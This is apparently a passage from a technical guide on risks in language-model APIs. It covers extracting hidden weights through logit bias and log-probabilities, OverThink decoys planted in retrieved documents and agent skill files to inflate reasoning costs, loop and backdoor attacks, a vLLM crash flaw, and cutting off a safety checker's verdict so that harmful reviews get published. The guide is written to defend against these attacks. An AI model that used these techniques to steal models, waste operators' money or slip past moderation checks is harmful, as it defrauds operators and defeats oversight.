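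Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Researchers instead compute the singular values of the collected scores, which measure how far the columns extend in each independent direction. They then look for the point where these values drop sharply to almost zero. Carlini and colleagues found this drop at almost exactly 2,048 for Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

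### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five of OpenAI's commercial models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
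| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They reported recovering matrices for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. The recovered matrices were not exact copies of *W*, because *W* can't be determined exactly from the scores alone. For example, doubling every number in *W* and halving every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged, as would many other transformations that cancel out in the same way.

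The final matrix is also a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, it contains 131 million parameters, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the earlier layers, which are not linear. What they recovered was not enough to run a copy of ada. They acknowledged that knowing this layer seemed to have no immediate practical consequences, and presented the result mainly as proof that an outsider can extract precise information from a commercial model.

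Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness, which they reported in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They took this for an overestimate of the model's width, since faulty responses can only add to the rank, and guessed that the true width was 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two. The width of babbage-002, which is 1,536 and not a power of two, weakens that guess. They also guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, but this depends on 4,096 being right, and they noted that the total could be much higher if only part of the model runs for each token.

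Finlayson and colleagues also found a shortcut. In the toy model, someone who already has the first two columns needs only the scores of A and B to work out the other scores for a new prompt. If both are 5, the multipliers must be 2 and 1, and the scores of C, D and E follow. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that this would cut the number of requests for each new prompt from at least 20,000 to about 800.

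Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should consider leaving this access in place because it also benefits customers. The set of score columns that a model can produce works like a fingerprint, and it differed even between successive training stages of the same small open model. A customer could use it to check whether a provider had quietly replaced a model, or whether a company was selling someone else's open model as its own. The argument has some force, because customers have few other ways to check which model is behind a name. But this check needs the same complete scores as the attack, so a provider can't block the attack without also preventing the check.

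### Working out an application's sampling settings

An application's temperature, top-p and top-k can also leak, even if its operator has fixed them and shows users only text. In the parcel example, "Monday" is 1.67 times as likely as "Tuesday", and an application with a temperature of 1 writes the two words in that ratio. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio is squared to 2.78. Someone who counts enough answers can estimate the temperature from the ratio.

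*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a method based on this principle. The method identified the type of sampling almost perfectly and estimated the settings closely, at costs from $0.80 to $40 for four versions of GPT-3. Besides the generated text, the attacker needed the underlying model's probabilities for its top two tokens, which are easy to get if the application uses an open model or one whose API returns log-probabilities. The researchers ran their tests on their own set-ups, so the figures may not hold for real products.

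The damage from someone working out a setting would usually be small. A competitor might save the cost of tuning, which Naseh and colleagues put at $63,000 in an example where people rate the output of nine configurations. But knowing a setting does not let anyone change it, so an operator who fixes the temperature in the backend still controls it.

### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to stop the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues say the changes were similar to the defenses they suggest, but don't list what each company did. Finlayson and colleagues believed that OpenAI was relying on attacks being inefficient without log-probabilities. OpenAI had already closed a related gap in 2023, when it stopped callers from combining log-probabilities with `echo`. That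 field repeated the prompt, so the combination also exposed the probabilities of the prompt's tokens.

The two papers discuss several possible changes, and each has a price for honest users.

| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops every method known in 2024 | Callers can no longer ban tokens or steer the choice of words |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Intended to stop it | Callers can no longer make a token more likely |
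| Remove log-probabilities | Makes it much slower | Classifiers lose their confidence scores |
| Reject requests that use both fields | Makes it about ten times as expensive | A classifier cannot restrict its labels and read their probabilities in one request |
| Add noise to the scores | Stops it if there is enough noise | Answers and confidence scores become less accurate |
| Limit the biased requests for each prompt | Stops it if the limit is low enough | The provider has to keep and pool records of all users' requests, which is a privacy risk |

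Rejecting the combination is a mild restriction, but it would raise the estimated cost of extracting the matrix from gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 only tenfold, from $8,000 to $80,000. A rival AI company that wanted the matrix could easily pay that.

Allowing only small biases does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues designed a method for a hypothetical API that returns a single log-probability and permits no bias except −1. Lowering one token's score makes the top token slightly more likely, and an attacker can calculate the lowered token's probability from the size of the increase. The results were accurate to about 6 bits instead of 23.

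This method casts some doubt on Carlini and colleagues' claim that a list of banned tokens would prevent their attack. Banning "the" in the parcel example would raise "Monday" from 50% to 52.6%, and a caller can calculate from that increase that "the" had a probability of 5%. The ban is safe only if the caller cannot see its effect on the log-probabilities. A provider could ensure this by always returning the log-probabilities as they were before any bias or ban, which would also keep both fields available to honest users.

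### Which OpenAI models still offer them

OpenAI still documents both fields in its chat API. A caller can request up to 20 alternatives for each token. According to the documentation, the server adds the bias before it draws a token. The documentation doesn't specify whether the returned log-probabilities include the bias, a detail the attack depended on.

The newer models can return log-probabilities only when they answer without reasoning first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* allows log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort is `none`, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability fields at any other effort. Some models have no `none` setting, including GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules out log-probabilities altogether.

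| Model | Log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's guidance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |

The changelog entry for the GPT-6.2 models does not mention the field. Neither guide gives a reason for these restrictions, which may have little to do with the attacks. When a model reasons before choosing a label, the label's probability is probably a weaker indication of how doubtful the case was.

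The API may not behave as documented. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported server errors when they asked GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternative tokens, even with reasoning off. Another developer found in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed JSON format, a common requirement for classifiers. These are individual tests, and OpenAI may have fixed the problems since.

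It is harder to establish which models accept a logit bias. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 guides do not list it among the unsupported fields, but the models may still reject it. The only specific report is one user's test in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, where `gpt-5-chat-latest` accepted a logit bias but rejected log-probabilities.

### What callers may still be able to recover

Removing the logit bias may not hide the scores permanently. Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings could also leak them over a series of requests. They also suggested a possible attack based on how companies store large models, with each number rounded to 4 or 8 bits. Only one of the matrices that would produce the same scores should consist of properly rounded numbers, so an attacker could in principle identify the real one. Finding it is a very hard computational problem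 in general, and they did not attempt it. Theoretical work such as *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines copying entire models through queries, but only for a simplified class that includes hidden Markov models, a much older technique.

The top few log-probabilities can also reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether a model's scores for one question reveal attributes of the input that the question did not concern. Small classifiers trained on the scores predicted many of these attributes better than chance. This worked even with only the top 20 scores, the number OpenAI's API can return, and in some cases with as few as 100 training examples. Classifiers that beat chance can still often be wrong, so their predictions are only hints about the input.

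Exposing log-probabilities matters most when callers cannot see the whole input. Application operators usually add hidden instructions to each user's message, and Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's output probabilities. Any visitor to the web shop could collect the data for such an attempt because its backend lets them obtain log-probabilities. The shop can prevent this by returning only the text of the answer.

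## Output length and number of answers: cost and server exhaustion

A shop that returns only the text of each answer still pays for every token the model generates. OWASP, the foundation behind the API list discussed earlier, also publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The tenth entry in its 2025 edition, Unbounded Consumption, covers applications that let users make excessive and uncontrolled requests. These requests can overload the server or run up a very large bill, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". The entry also covers copying a model through its API, so it includes the log-probability attacks of 2024.

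### The most a request can cost

An operator can calculate an upper bound on the cost of a request before sending it. If the prompt has $I$ tokens and the caller asks for $n$ answers of up to $L$ tokens each, then

$$\text{cost} \le s\,(I\,p_{\text{in}} + n\,L\,p_{\text{out}}) + F$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per input and output token, $s$ is the surcharge factor for a faster service tier, and $F$ stands for tool fees, such as those for web searches.

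For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A 1,000-token answer costs 5 cents, and an answer of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens, costs $6.40. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper.

When a GPT-6 Astra prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for the entire request. The model accepts prompts of up to 922,000 tokens.

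| Prompt tokens | Output cap | Speed | Input cost | Output cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Standard | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.06 |
| 1,000 | 128,000 | Standard | $0.01 | $6.40 | $6.41 |
| 922,000 | 128,000 | Standard | $18.44 | $9.60 | $28.04 |
| 922,000 | 128,000 | Fast | $36.88 | $19.20 | $56.08 |

In the third row, about two thirds of the cost comes from the prompt. Reducing the output cap to 500 tokens would still leave a bill of about $18.48, so limiting only the output leaves most of the cost uncontrolled. The exact limit on prompt length also matters because of the surcharge. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one more token raises that to $5.44.

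Other models have different thresholds or none. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, while Claude Opus 5 has no long-context surcharge.

Prompt caching, in which the provider stores a prompt for reuse, can also raise the input price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives $12.50 per million tokens for storing a GPT-6 Astra prompt for 30 minutes and $25 for 12 hours. Later requests can read the stored text for $1 per million. Caching saves money when many requests share a long prompt, but a strict upper bound has to use the highest input price a caller can trigger. If OpenAI stored the whole prompt in the third row for 12 hours, the bound would be $55.70.

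The speed factor depends on the `service_tier` field. An operator can set a default tier for a project, but a request can override it, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*. Setting the default to standard speed therefore does not stop a caller from choosing fast mode at twice the price. Fast mode was called priority processing until July 2026, and OpenAI still accepts `priority` as a value, so a backend that rejects only `fast` would still let callers use fast mode.

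An even faster tier, Ultrafast, costs three times the standard rate for the GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. A full-length GPT-6.2 Astra answer costs $5.12 at standard speed and would cost $30.72 at the later Ultrafast rate. Callers can use Ultrafast only if the operator's organization has access to it.

Tools make the maximum cost harder to calculate because the operator does not know the full input in advance. OpenAI charges one cent for a web search with its current tool, but it also bills the retrieved text as input tokens. A model that runs 50 searches adds 50 cents in fees and an unknown amount of text, so the operator also needs to limit the number of tool calls. Some tools are also billed by time. A 64 GB container, a temporary machine where the model can run code, costs $1.92 for 20 minutes.

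The number of answers multiplies only the output part of the formula. With `n` at 128 and a cap of 1,000 tokens, the server can generate 128,000 tokens, as many as in the longest possible GPT-6 Astra answer. A backend that checks the cap but not `n` would accept this request. OpenAI's newer models reject `n`, so a caller who wants several answers has to send separate requests, and the operator pays for the prompt each time.

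### Why the cap does not determine the bill

Most requests cost far less than the upper bound. Even with a cap of 128,000 tokens, a model answering a customer who asks where a parcel is writes a sentence or two and then produces its end token. A caller who wants to waste the shop's money must also send text that leads to a long answer, such as a request for an entire book.

The number of tokens a task needs also varies widely between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same input and output prices as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI estimates that Astra costs only 5% as much per task as Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. OpenAI was comparing its own model with a competitor's, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that it ran Astra one level below the maximum reasoning effort and Fable at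 the maximum.

Higher reasoning effort can raise the bill without lengthening the visible answer. Anthropic bills reasoning tokens as output even when it does not return their text. At Claude Opus 5's price of $25 per million output tokens, a 300-token reply costs about three quarters of a cent. If the model first generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a reply of the same length costs almost 26 cents.

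Costs can rise without any attack. A request to Claude Opus 4.8 that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it, while the same request to Opus 5 runs with reasoning on and its text hidden. The two models have the same prices, but a developer who changes only the model name can pay more per answer because of the added reasoning. Anthropic also warns that the highest effort setting can cause overthinking on simple tasks. For the top two settings, it recommends starting with an output cap of at least 64,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, the output can cost up to $1.60 per request.

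A shop that checks only the length of its replies would not notice that a visitor had raised the reasoning effort. To detect this, it has to record how many output tokens the provider billed.

### Text that makes a model reason for longer

Reasoning models sometimes waste tokens on ordinary questions. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3. When a question lacks necessary information, they may keep repeating the same reasoning instead of saying they can't answer, according to research cited in *Inducing Overthink* (2026).

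An attacker can cause such waste deliberately, even without sending the request. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) describes an attack on applications that use web pages or other outside documents to answer users' questions. The attacker adds an unrelated problem to a document that the application is likely to retrieve. The model works through this problem in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual, so the user sees nothing wrong and the operator pays for the extra reasoning.

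Problems that people find easier can use more tokens than harder ones. Across three models, a Sudoku puzzle took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps they can check, because they keep correcting themselves.

In their largest experiment, the researchers added the same general-purpose decoy to documents given to nine models. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for six of them on two sets of factual questions. The SQuAD questions came with a short passage and the FreshQA questions with long web pages.

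| Model | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, with decoy | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 570 | 7,150 |
| o3-mini | 140 | 4,900 | 560 | 2,180 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2,940 | 560 | 3,610 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 | 4,450 | 550 | 3,190 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 | 6,120 | 450 | 5,820 |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 | 2,870 | 340 | 1,710 |

Kumar and colleagues report that the decoy increased o1's reasoning 46-fold on SQuAD and 13-fold on FreshQA. In both cases, o1 spent roughly 7,000 tokens on the decoy. The SQuAD multiple is larger because o1 normally needs so little reasoning for those questions. The absolute number is more useful for estimating a loss. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, 7,440 tokens would cost 37 cents, compared with 0.8 cents for the normal 160. A few such answers hardly matter, but a decoy on a popular page could affect thousands of requests.

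The attack's decoy also added only about 330 tokens to the SQuAD prompts, and o1 produced about 22 extra reasoning tokens for each token added. Accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points. The largest fall was from 80% to 66%, for Claude 3.7 on a set of murder mysteries, but that set had only about 50 questions, so the fall amounts to roughly seven more wrong answers.

Decoys tuned for a particular document had a larger effect. One version raised GPT-5's reasoning from about 560 tokens to 15,500. The attacker does not need access to the target model, because decoys developed on one model also work on others. Decoys developed on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than the 10.5-fold increase from decoys developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

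Kumar and colleagues also tested coding agents, programs that use a model to write and run code over many steps. They placed decoys in files the agents would read, including skill files, which contain instructions for a type of task. With the decoys, reasoning rose 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran the Kimi K2.6 model. All the generated programs still passed their tests.

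The reasoning multiples leave out most of the extra tokens that Codex and Claude Code produced. Codex used about 600 more reasoning tokens, but its other output grew by several thousand tokens because it wrote additional files to solve the decoy. Claude Code showed the same pattern. An operator who wants to detect this kind of attack on an agent should therefore count all output tokens.

The researchers' figures give mixed support for their conclusion that newer models are more vulnerable. GPT-5 used more tokens than the older o3-mini on FreshQA with the decoy, but fewer on SQuAD. Claude Fable 5 generated about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Higher prices make each wasted token more expensive, but the evidence that newer models generally waste more tokens is weak.

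#### Attacks by the caller

A caller can also send text designed to prolong the model's reasoning. An API customer who does this with their own key pays for the extra reasoning, so the attack makes more sense against a service that is free or charges a flat fee. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) argues that short prompts are the most dangerous because, as in older network attacks, a small input that triggers a large output costs the attacker little and the provider a lot. Earlier attacks often used meaningless strings of characters, which a provider can detect by measuring how improbable the text is, so attackers have an incentive to write prompts that read like normal questions.

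Some attacks push a model into a loop that it does not leave on its own. Wang et al. (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, measured a 33.86-fold increase in tokens when they used an existing attack, Deadlock, on a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. *RECUR* (2026) reports that prompts designed to cause these loops reduced the token throughput of all its target models by about 90% in a simulation.

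An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. The survey of resource-consumption threats describes backdoor attacks, in which a particular trigger in the prompt makes the altered model reason excessively. This mainly threatens organizations that download models from sources they do not know well, and a test without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor.

#### How well defenses work

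Filters for harmful prompts are a poor defense against decoys such as Sudoku puzzles, because the puzzles are not harmful. Kumar and colleagues tested three products that detect unsafe prompts or hidden instructions (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard), and none flagged the decoys.

In two further tests, another model processed the retrieved documents first. In one, it kept only the parts relevant to the question, and in the other it paraphrased the text. Without an attack, the target model used 540 reasoning tokens and answered 60% of the questions correctly. With a general decoy and no defense, it used 3,710 tokens.

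| Defense | Type of decoy | Reasoning tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | General | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored to the document | 450 | 30% |
| Rewriting | General | 250 | 50% |
| Rewriting | Tailored to the document | 820 | 40% |

Filtering did badly against the general decoy, apparently because the filter kept the decoy and removed the text needed for the answer. Rewriting did much better, even though Kumar and colleagues call the defenses largely ineffective. It cut reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal level, with some loss of accuracy. But all the accuracy figures are multiples of ten, which suggests a very small test, and with no defense, accuracy was 100% under attack and only 60% without an attack. These results are too noisy to show how much either method reduces accuracy.

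Rewriting also costs money. To rewrite a 7,000-token page, the second model has to generate about 7,000 tokens, nearly as many as o1 wastes on the decoy. The defense saves money only if the second model is much cheaper or if many requests use the same rewritten page.

Wang and colleagues propose a monitor that reads the reasoning as the model produces it and looks for problems such as loops and departures from the task. This approach suits providers and organizations that host their own models, but an application operator can't use it if the provider hides the reasoning.

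Operators control the output cap and the reasoning effort. A cap of 2,000 tokens would have stopped most of the decoys in the first table well before they reached their full token count, but the user might then get an incomplete answer or none. Kumar and colleagues also suggest choosing the effort from the user's question alone, because an attacker could otherwise use the retrieved document to request more reasoning.

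### How requests exhaust a server

Server capacity is the scarce resource for an organization that runs its own model. Suppose a server can work on 32 answers at once and generates 50 tokens per second for each. A 500-token answer takes ten seconds, so the server completes about three answers a second. If someone sends 32 requests that each produce 30,000 tokens, everyone else waits ten minutes. Long answers can also reduce how many requests the server can handle at once, because it has to keep data for every token of an unfinished answer in the graphics processor's memory.

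A caller may not need a prompt that leads to a long answer. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, accepts a field named `ignore_eos`, which makes generation continue after the model has produced its end token. If a server lets callers set this field, they can make an answer run all the way to the output cap.

#### A crash before the first token

A flaw in vLLM shows that a generation setting can stop a server before the model has done any work. NVD's *CVE-2026-34756 Detail* (2026), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, concerns the `n` field in vLLM's OpenAI-compatible API. The crash happens in four steps:

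1. A caller sends one request with an extremely large value for `n`.
2. vLLM does not compare the value with an upper limit.
3. It starts to make a copy of the request in memory for each answer. This work blocks the event loop, the part of the program that handles all connections in turn, so other clients get no response.
4. After millions of copies, the machine runs out of memory and the server crashes.

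If each copy took up 10 kilobytes, for example, ten million copies would need 100 gigabytes. The copying happens before the request reaches the scheduler, which decides when the model works on each request. Neither an output cap of one token nor a limit that counts generated tokens would help, because the model never generates any.

The flaw affects versions from 0.1.0 until 0.19.0, which fixed it. Operators of older versions can protect themselves by rejecting large values of `n` before requests reach vLLM.

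The published descriptions are inconsistent about who can exploit the vulnerability. According to the text, an unauthenticated attacker, meaning someone without a key or account, can send the request. But OSV's *CVE-2026-34756* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives a severity of 6.5 out of 10, which is calculated for an attacker with low-level privileges. If no privileges were required, the same formula would give 7.5, which counts as high instead of medium. NVD had not published its own score when it last updated its entry in April 2026.

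Both can be right, depending on the installation. vLLM asks for an API key only if the operator has configured one. If no key is set, anyone who can reach the server over the network can crash it, so the operator should treat the flaw as the more serious of the two. If the server is behind a login, the attacker needs an account, but any ordinary user's account is enough.

#### Similar flaws in other fields

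Other settings had already caused this kind of problem in vLLM before the `n` field did. In CVE-2024-8939, a large value of `best_of`, which makes the server generate several answers and return the best, could exhaust the server's resources. In CVE-2025-62426, certain values of `chat_template_kwargs`, the message-formatting field mentioned earlier, could keep the server busy for long periods and delay everyone else's requests.

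llama.cpp, another open-source program for running models, had a more serious flaw in a field that controls what happens when a conversation no longer fits in the model's context. According to CVE-2026-21869, the server accepted a negative value for `n_discard`, the number of old tokens to drop. Once the context was full, this made the program write outside the memory reserved for it. Such errors can crash a program and sometimes allow an attacker to run their own code.

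In all these cases, the server used a value from the request without first checking that it was valid. Limits on generated tokens take effect too late to prevent this kind of error. The server, or a gateway in front of it, has to check every field when the request arrives, including fields that its own application never uses.

### What a stolen key can cost

Someone with a stolen key can choose the settings that bring each request closest to the upper bound and send as many requests as the account allows. Build, the lowest usage tier that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra, allows one million tokens a minute. If all of them were standard-price output, the cost would be $50 a minute, or $72,000 a day. A spending limit might stop the thief earlier, and some of the tokens would be cheaper input.

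Rate limits may offer less protection as the theft continues, because the thief's own spending could help to raise them. OpenAI automatically moves accounts to higher usage tiers as they send more requests and spend more. The highest tier it lists for GPT-6 Astra allows 40 million tokens a minute, or up to $2,000 a minute at the standard output price.

The security company Sysdig described thefts of this kind in 2024 and named them LLMjacking. Attackers had used stolen cloud credentials to access language models hosted by several companies. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. Like the calculation above, this figure assumes the attacker uses the account's full quota, so it does not represent a typical bill.

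A key can also become valuable to thieves after its owner has published it. Google had long told developers that they could put keys for services such as Maps in the code of public web pages. In 2026, another security company, Truffle Security, reported that such a key could also give access to Gemini, Google's family of language models, if someone enabled the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project. The website would still work as before, so its owner might not notice the change until the bill arrived.

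## Output caps and reasoning settings: effects on answers and safety checks

A low output cap limits what a caller can spend, but it can also cut answers short, because the server stops generating at the cap, even in the middle of a sentence. Anthropic does not pass `max_tokens` to the model, so the model cannot plan an answer that fits. If the cap is 50 tokens, a customer who wants a full explanation gets only the opening of a long answer.

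### How a program can tell that an answer is incomplete

Each response includes a stop reason, a field that gives the cause of the stop. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values.

| Stop reason | Why generation stopped |
|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model finished its answer |
| `max_tokens` | The answer reached the output cap |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The conversation and answer filled the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once |
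| `stop_sequence` | The model wrote a stop string that the caller had supplied |
| `tool_use` | The model is calling a tool that the application has to run |
| `pause_turn` | A series of tool calls on Anthropic's servers reached its limit, by default 10 rounds |
| `refusal` | The model or a safety classifier declined the request |

The server reports success in all of these cases, so a program that checks only for errors will treat an incomplete answer as complete. If the server streams the answer, sending each piece as the model produces it, the stop reason arrives only near the end, when the user may already have read the text.

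Changing the model can make an existing cap too small. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models split text into tokens differently and can use up to about 35% more tokens for the same text. A reply of 450 tokens could therefore grow to about 608 and no longer fit under a cap of 500. Claude Opus 5 also writes longer replies than earlier Opus models. Lowering its reasoning effort reduces thinking but doesn't reliably shorten the reply, so Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends asking for brevity in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a verbosity setting (`low`, `medium` or `high`) that steers the model toward a shorter or longer answer without cutting it off.

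### Budgets the model can see

Anthropic's *Task budgets* also describes a limit that the server shows to the model, as a running countdown in the conversation. A task budget covers everything the model does in response to one user message, which may take many requests if the model uses tools. The model uses the countdown to pace its work and finish with a summary before the budget runs out.

In Anthropic's example, a model has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems. It spends 5,000 on thinking and its first tool call, which leaves 95,000. The tool returns 2,800 tokens of results, and the model uses another 4,000 to think and make a second call, leaving 88,200. The second result takes 1,200 tokens and the final report 6,000, so the model finishes with 81,000 left.

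The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it to complete an action that would be worse to interrupt. `max_tokens` is the only enforced limit on each request. The budget is a poor measure of cost because it counts each piece of text once, while the application resends the whole conversation with every request. The example used 19,000 tokens of budget, but the application sent about 20,800 input tokens and the model generated 15,000 output tokens. The smallest budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, which is too high to be useful for a shop assistant whose replies take 300.

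Anthropic warns that a model with too little budget may do the task less thoroughly and cite the budget as the reason. If a caller could cut the security check's budget to 20,000 tokens, the model might examine fewer files and still return the normal stop reason, `end_turn`. An operator who relies on such a check should set the budget in the backend.

### Answers that lose their end

The harm from cutting off an answer depends on what the missing part would have contained. For example, a customer might ask the shop's assistant how to use a drain cleaner, and the model might explain the steps before warning against mixing it with bleach. If the answer reaches the token cap after the steps, the customer gets usable instructions without the warning. Asking the model to put warnings first reduces this risk. It also helps when callers can set stop strings, since a stop string such as "Warning"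 would otherwise end the answer right after the steps, whatever the cap.

Truncation causes different problems for programs that read the output. Many applications ask for JSON, a structured format in which every opening bracket needs a closing one. If a refund of 150 dollars is cut off as `{"refund": 15`, an ordinary JSON parser rejects it, which is the safe result. But some programs repair incomplete JSON by adding the missing bracket, and they would read a refund of 15 dollars. A plain list with one item per line has no closing bracket, so a list of 40 recalled products that stops after 25 looks complete.

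Tool calls can be cut off in the same way. A tool call is a structured message in which the model names a function and the values to run it with. Anthropic advises developers to check whether a truncated response ends with a tool call and, if so, to repeat the request with a higher cap. For ordinary text, it suggests adding a notice that the answer is incomplete, or asking the model to continue. Its sample code for continuing makes at most three requests. Without such a limit, the cap would no longer control costs, because the program could keep requesting more text.

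### Thinking that uses up the cap

A reasoning model can reach the output cap before it starts its answer, because its reasoning tokens (Anthropic calls them thinking) come first and count toward the cap. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists truncated or missing text as a common result and recommends raising the cap or lowering the effort.

Switching from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 can easily cause this problem, because Opus 5 turned thinking on by default. Suppose the shop's cap is 500 tokens and a typical reply takes 300. On Opus 4.8, the reply fits. On Opus 5, 350 tokens of thinking would leave only 150 for the reply, and 500 tokens of thinking would leave none. The shop would still pay for all 500 tokens in either case.

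The response format also changes. Opus 5 can return a thinking block before the reply, and the server leaves that block's text empty by default. Code that takes the first block as the reply therefore fails or finds no text, even when the reply is complete. Anthropic now lists Opus 5 as a legacy model, but upgrading to its successor, Opus 5.5, does not remove the problem because thinking is always on in that model.

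### A safety checker whose verdict is cut off

Many applications use a second model to check text before they act on it. Suppose the shop has a model read each customer review before publication. The prompt tells the checker to write a short reason and then, on the last line, either `VERDICT: SAFE` or `VERDICT: UNSAFE`. The shop uses this code to interpret the response:

```js
function visibleText(response) {
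  return response.content
    .filter(block => block.type === "text")
    .map(block => block.text)
    .join("");
}

function mayPublish(response) {
  return !visibleText(response).includes("VERDICT: UNSAFE");
}
```

The first function collects the visible text and skips any thinking. The second allows publication unless that text contains the unsafe verdict. This works when the responses are complete.

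Suppose a customer posts a review that threatens an employee. The checker's cap is 300 tokens, and the model uses 280 of them for reasoning. It then writes "The review names an employee and says that the writer will wait for her" and reaches the cap before giving a verdict. The shop's code treats the absence of `VERDICT: UNSAFE` as approval, so it publishes the threat even though the model had recognized it.

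A safer version requires a complete response and an explicit approval:

```js
function mayPublish(response) {
  if (response.stop_reason !== "end_turn") return false;
  const lines = visibleText(response).trim().split("\n");
  return lines.at(-1).trim() === "VERDICT: SAFE";
}
```

The two versions give the same result only when the verdict arrives.

| Checker's response | Stop reason | First version | Second version |
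|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with `VERDICT: SAFE` | `end_turn` | Publishes | Publishes |
| Ends with `VERDICT: UNSAFE` | `end_turn` | Rejects | Rejects |
| Stops before the verdict | `max_tokens` | Publishes | Rejects |
| Contains only thinking | `max_tokens` | Publishes | Rejects |
| Checker declines to read the review | `refusal` | Publishes | Rejects |
| Is empty | `end_turn` | Publishes | Rejects |

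The refusal row is perhaps the most serious, because the most harmful reviews are the ones most likely to make the checker decline. The case in the last row can also happen. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes returns an empty response with the stop reason `end_turn`, usually after tool results, so the code cannot rely on the stop reason alone. Looking only for the safe verdict is not enough either. If a review contained the line `VERDICT: SAFE` and the checker quoted it just before reaching the cap, the last line of its output would look like an approval.

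A visitor could cut the checker off in two ways. If the backend applies the caller's settings to both the assistant and the checker, a very low cap disables the check. Even if the operator fixes every setting, a visitor can write a long or puzzling review that keeps the checker reasoning until it reaches the cap. The decoy problems in Kumar and colleagues' experiments made models do this, although the researchers wanted to waste money rather than avoid a check.

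Rejecting every incomplete response will also reject some harmless reviews, because the checker's responses to them will sometimes exceed the cap. The shop could repeat the check once with a higher cap and send any review that still has no verdict to an employee. It could also ask for the verdict before the reason, so that the cap is more likely to cut off only the reason. However, a checker that doesn't reason before answering would then choose a verdict before working through the review, which may make it less accurate.

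### Long conversations that lose their beginning

An answer can also suffer because the model never received part of the input. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context window, the server must reject the request or leave something out. OpenAI's Responses API lets the caller choose with the `truncation` field. According to the documentation in OpenAI's Ruby library, the default value, `disabled`, makes the request fail with an error, while `auto` drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits.

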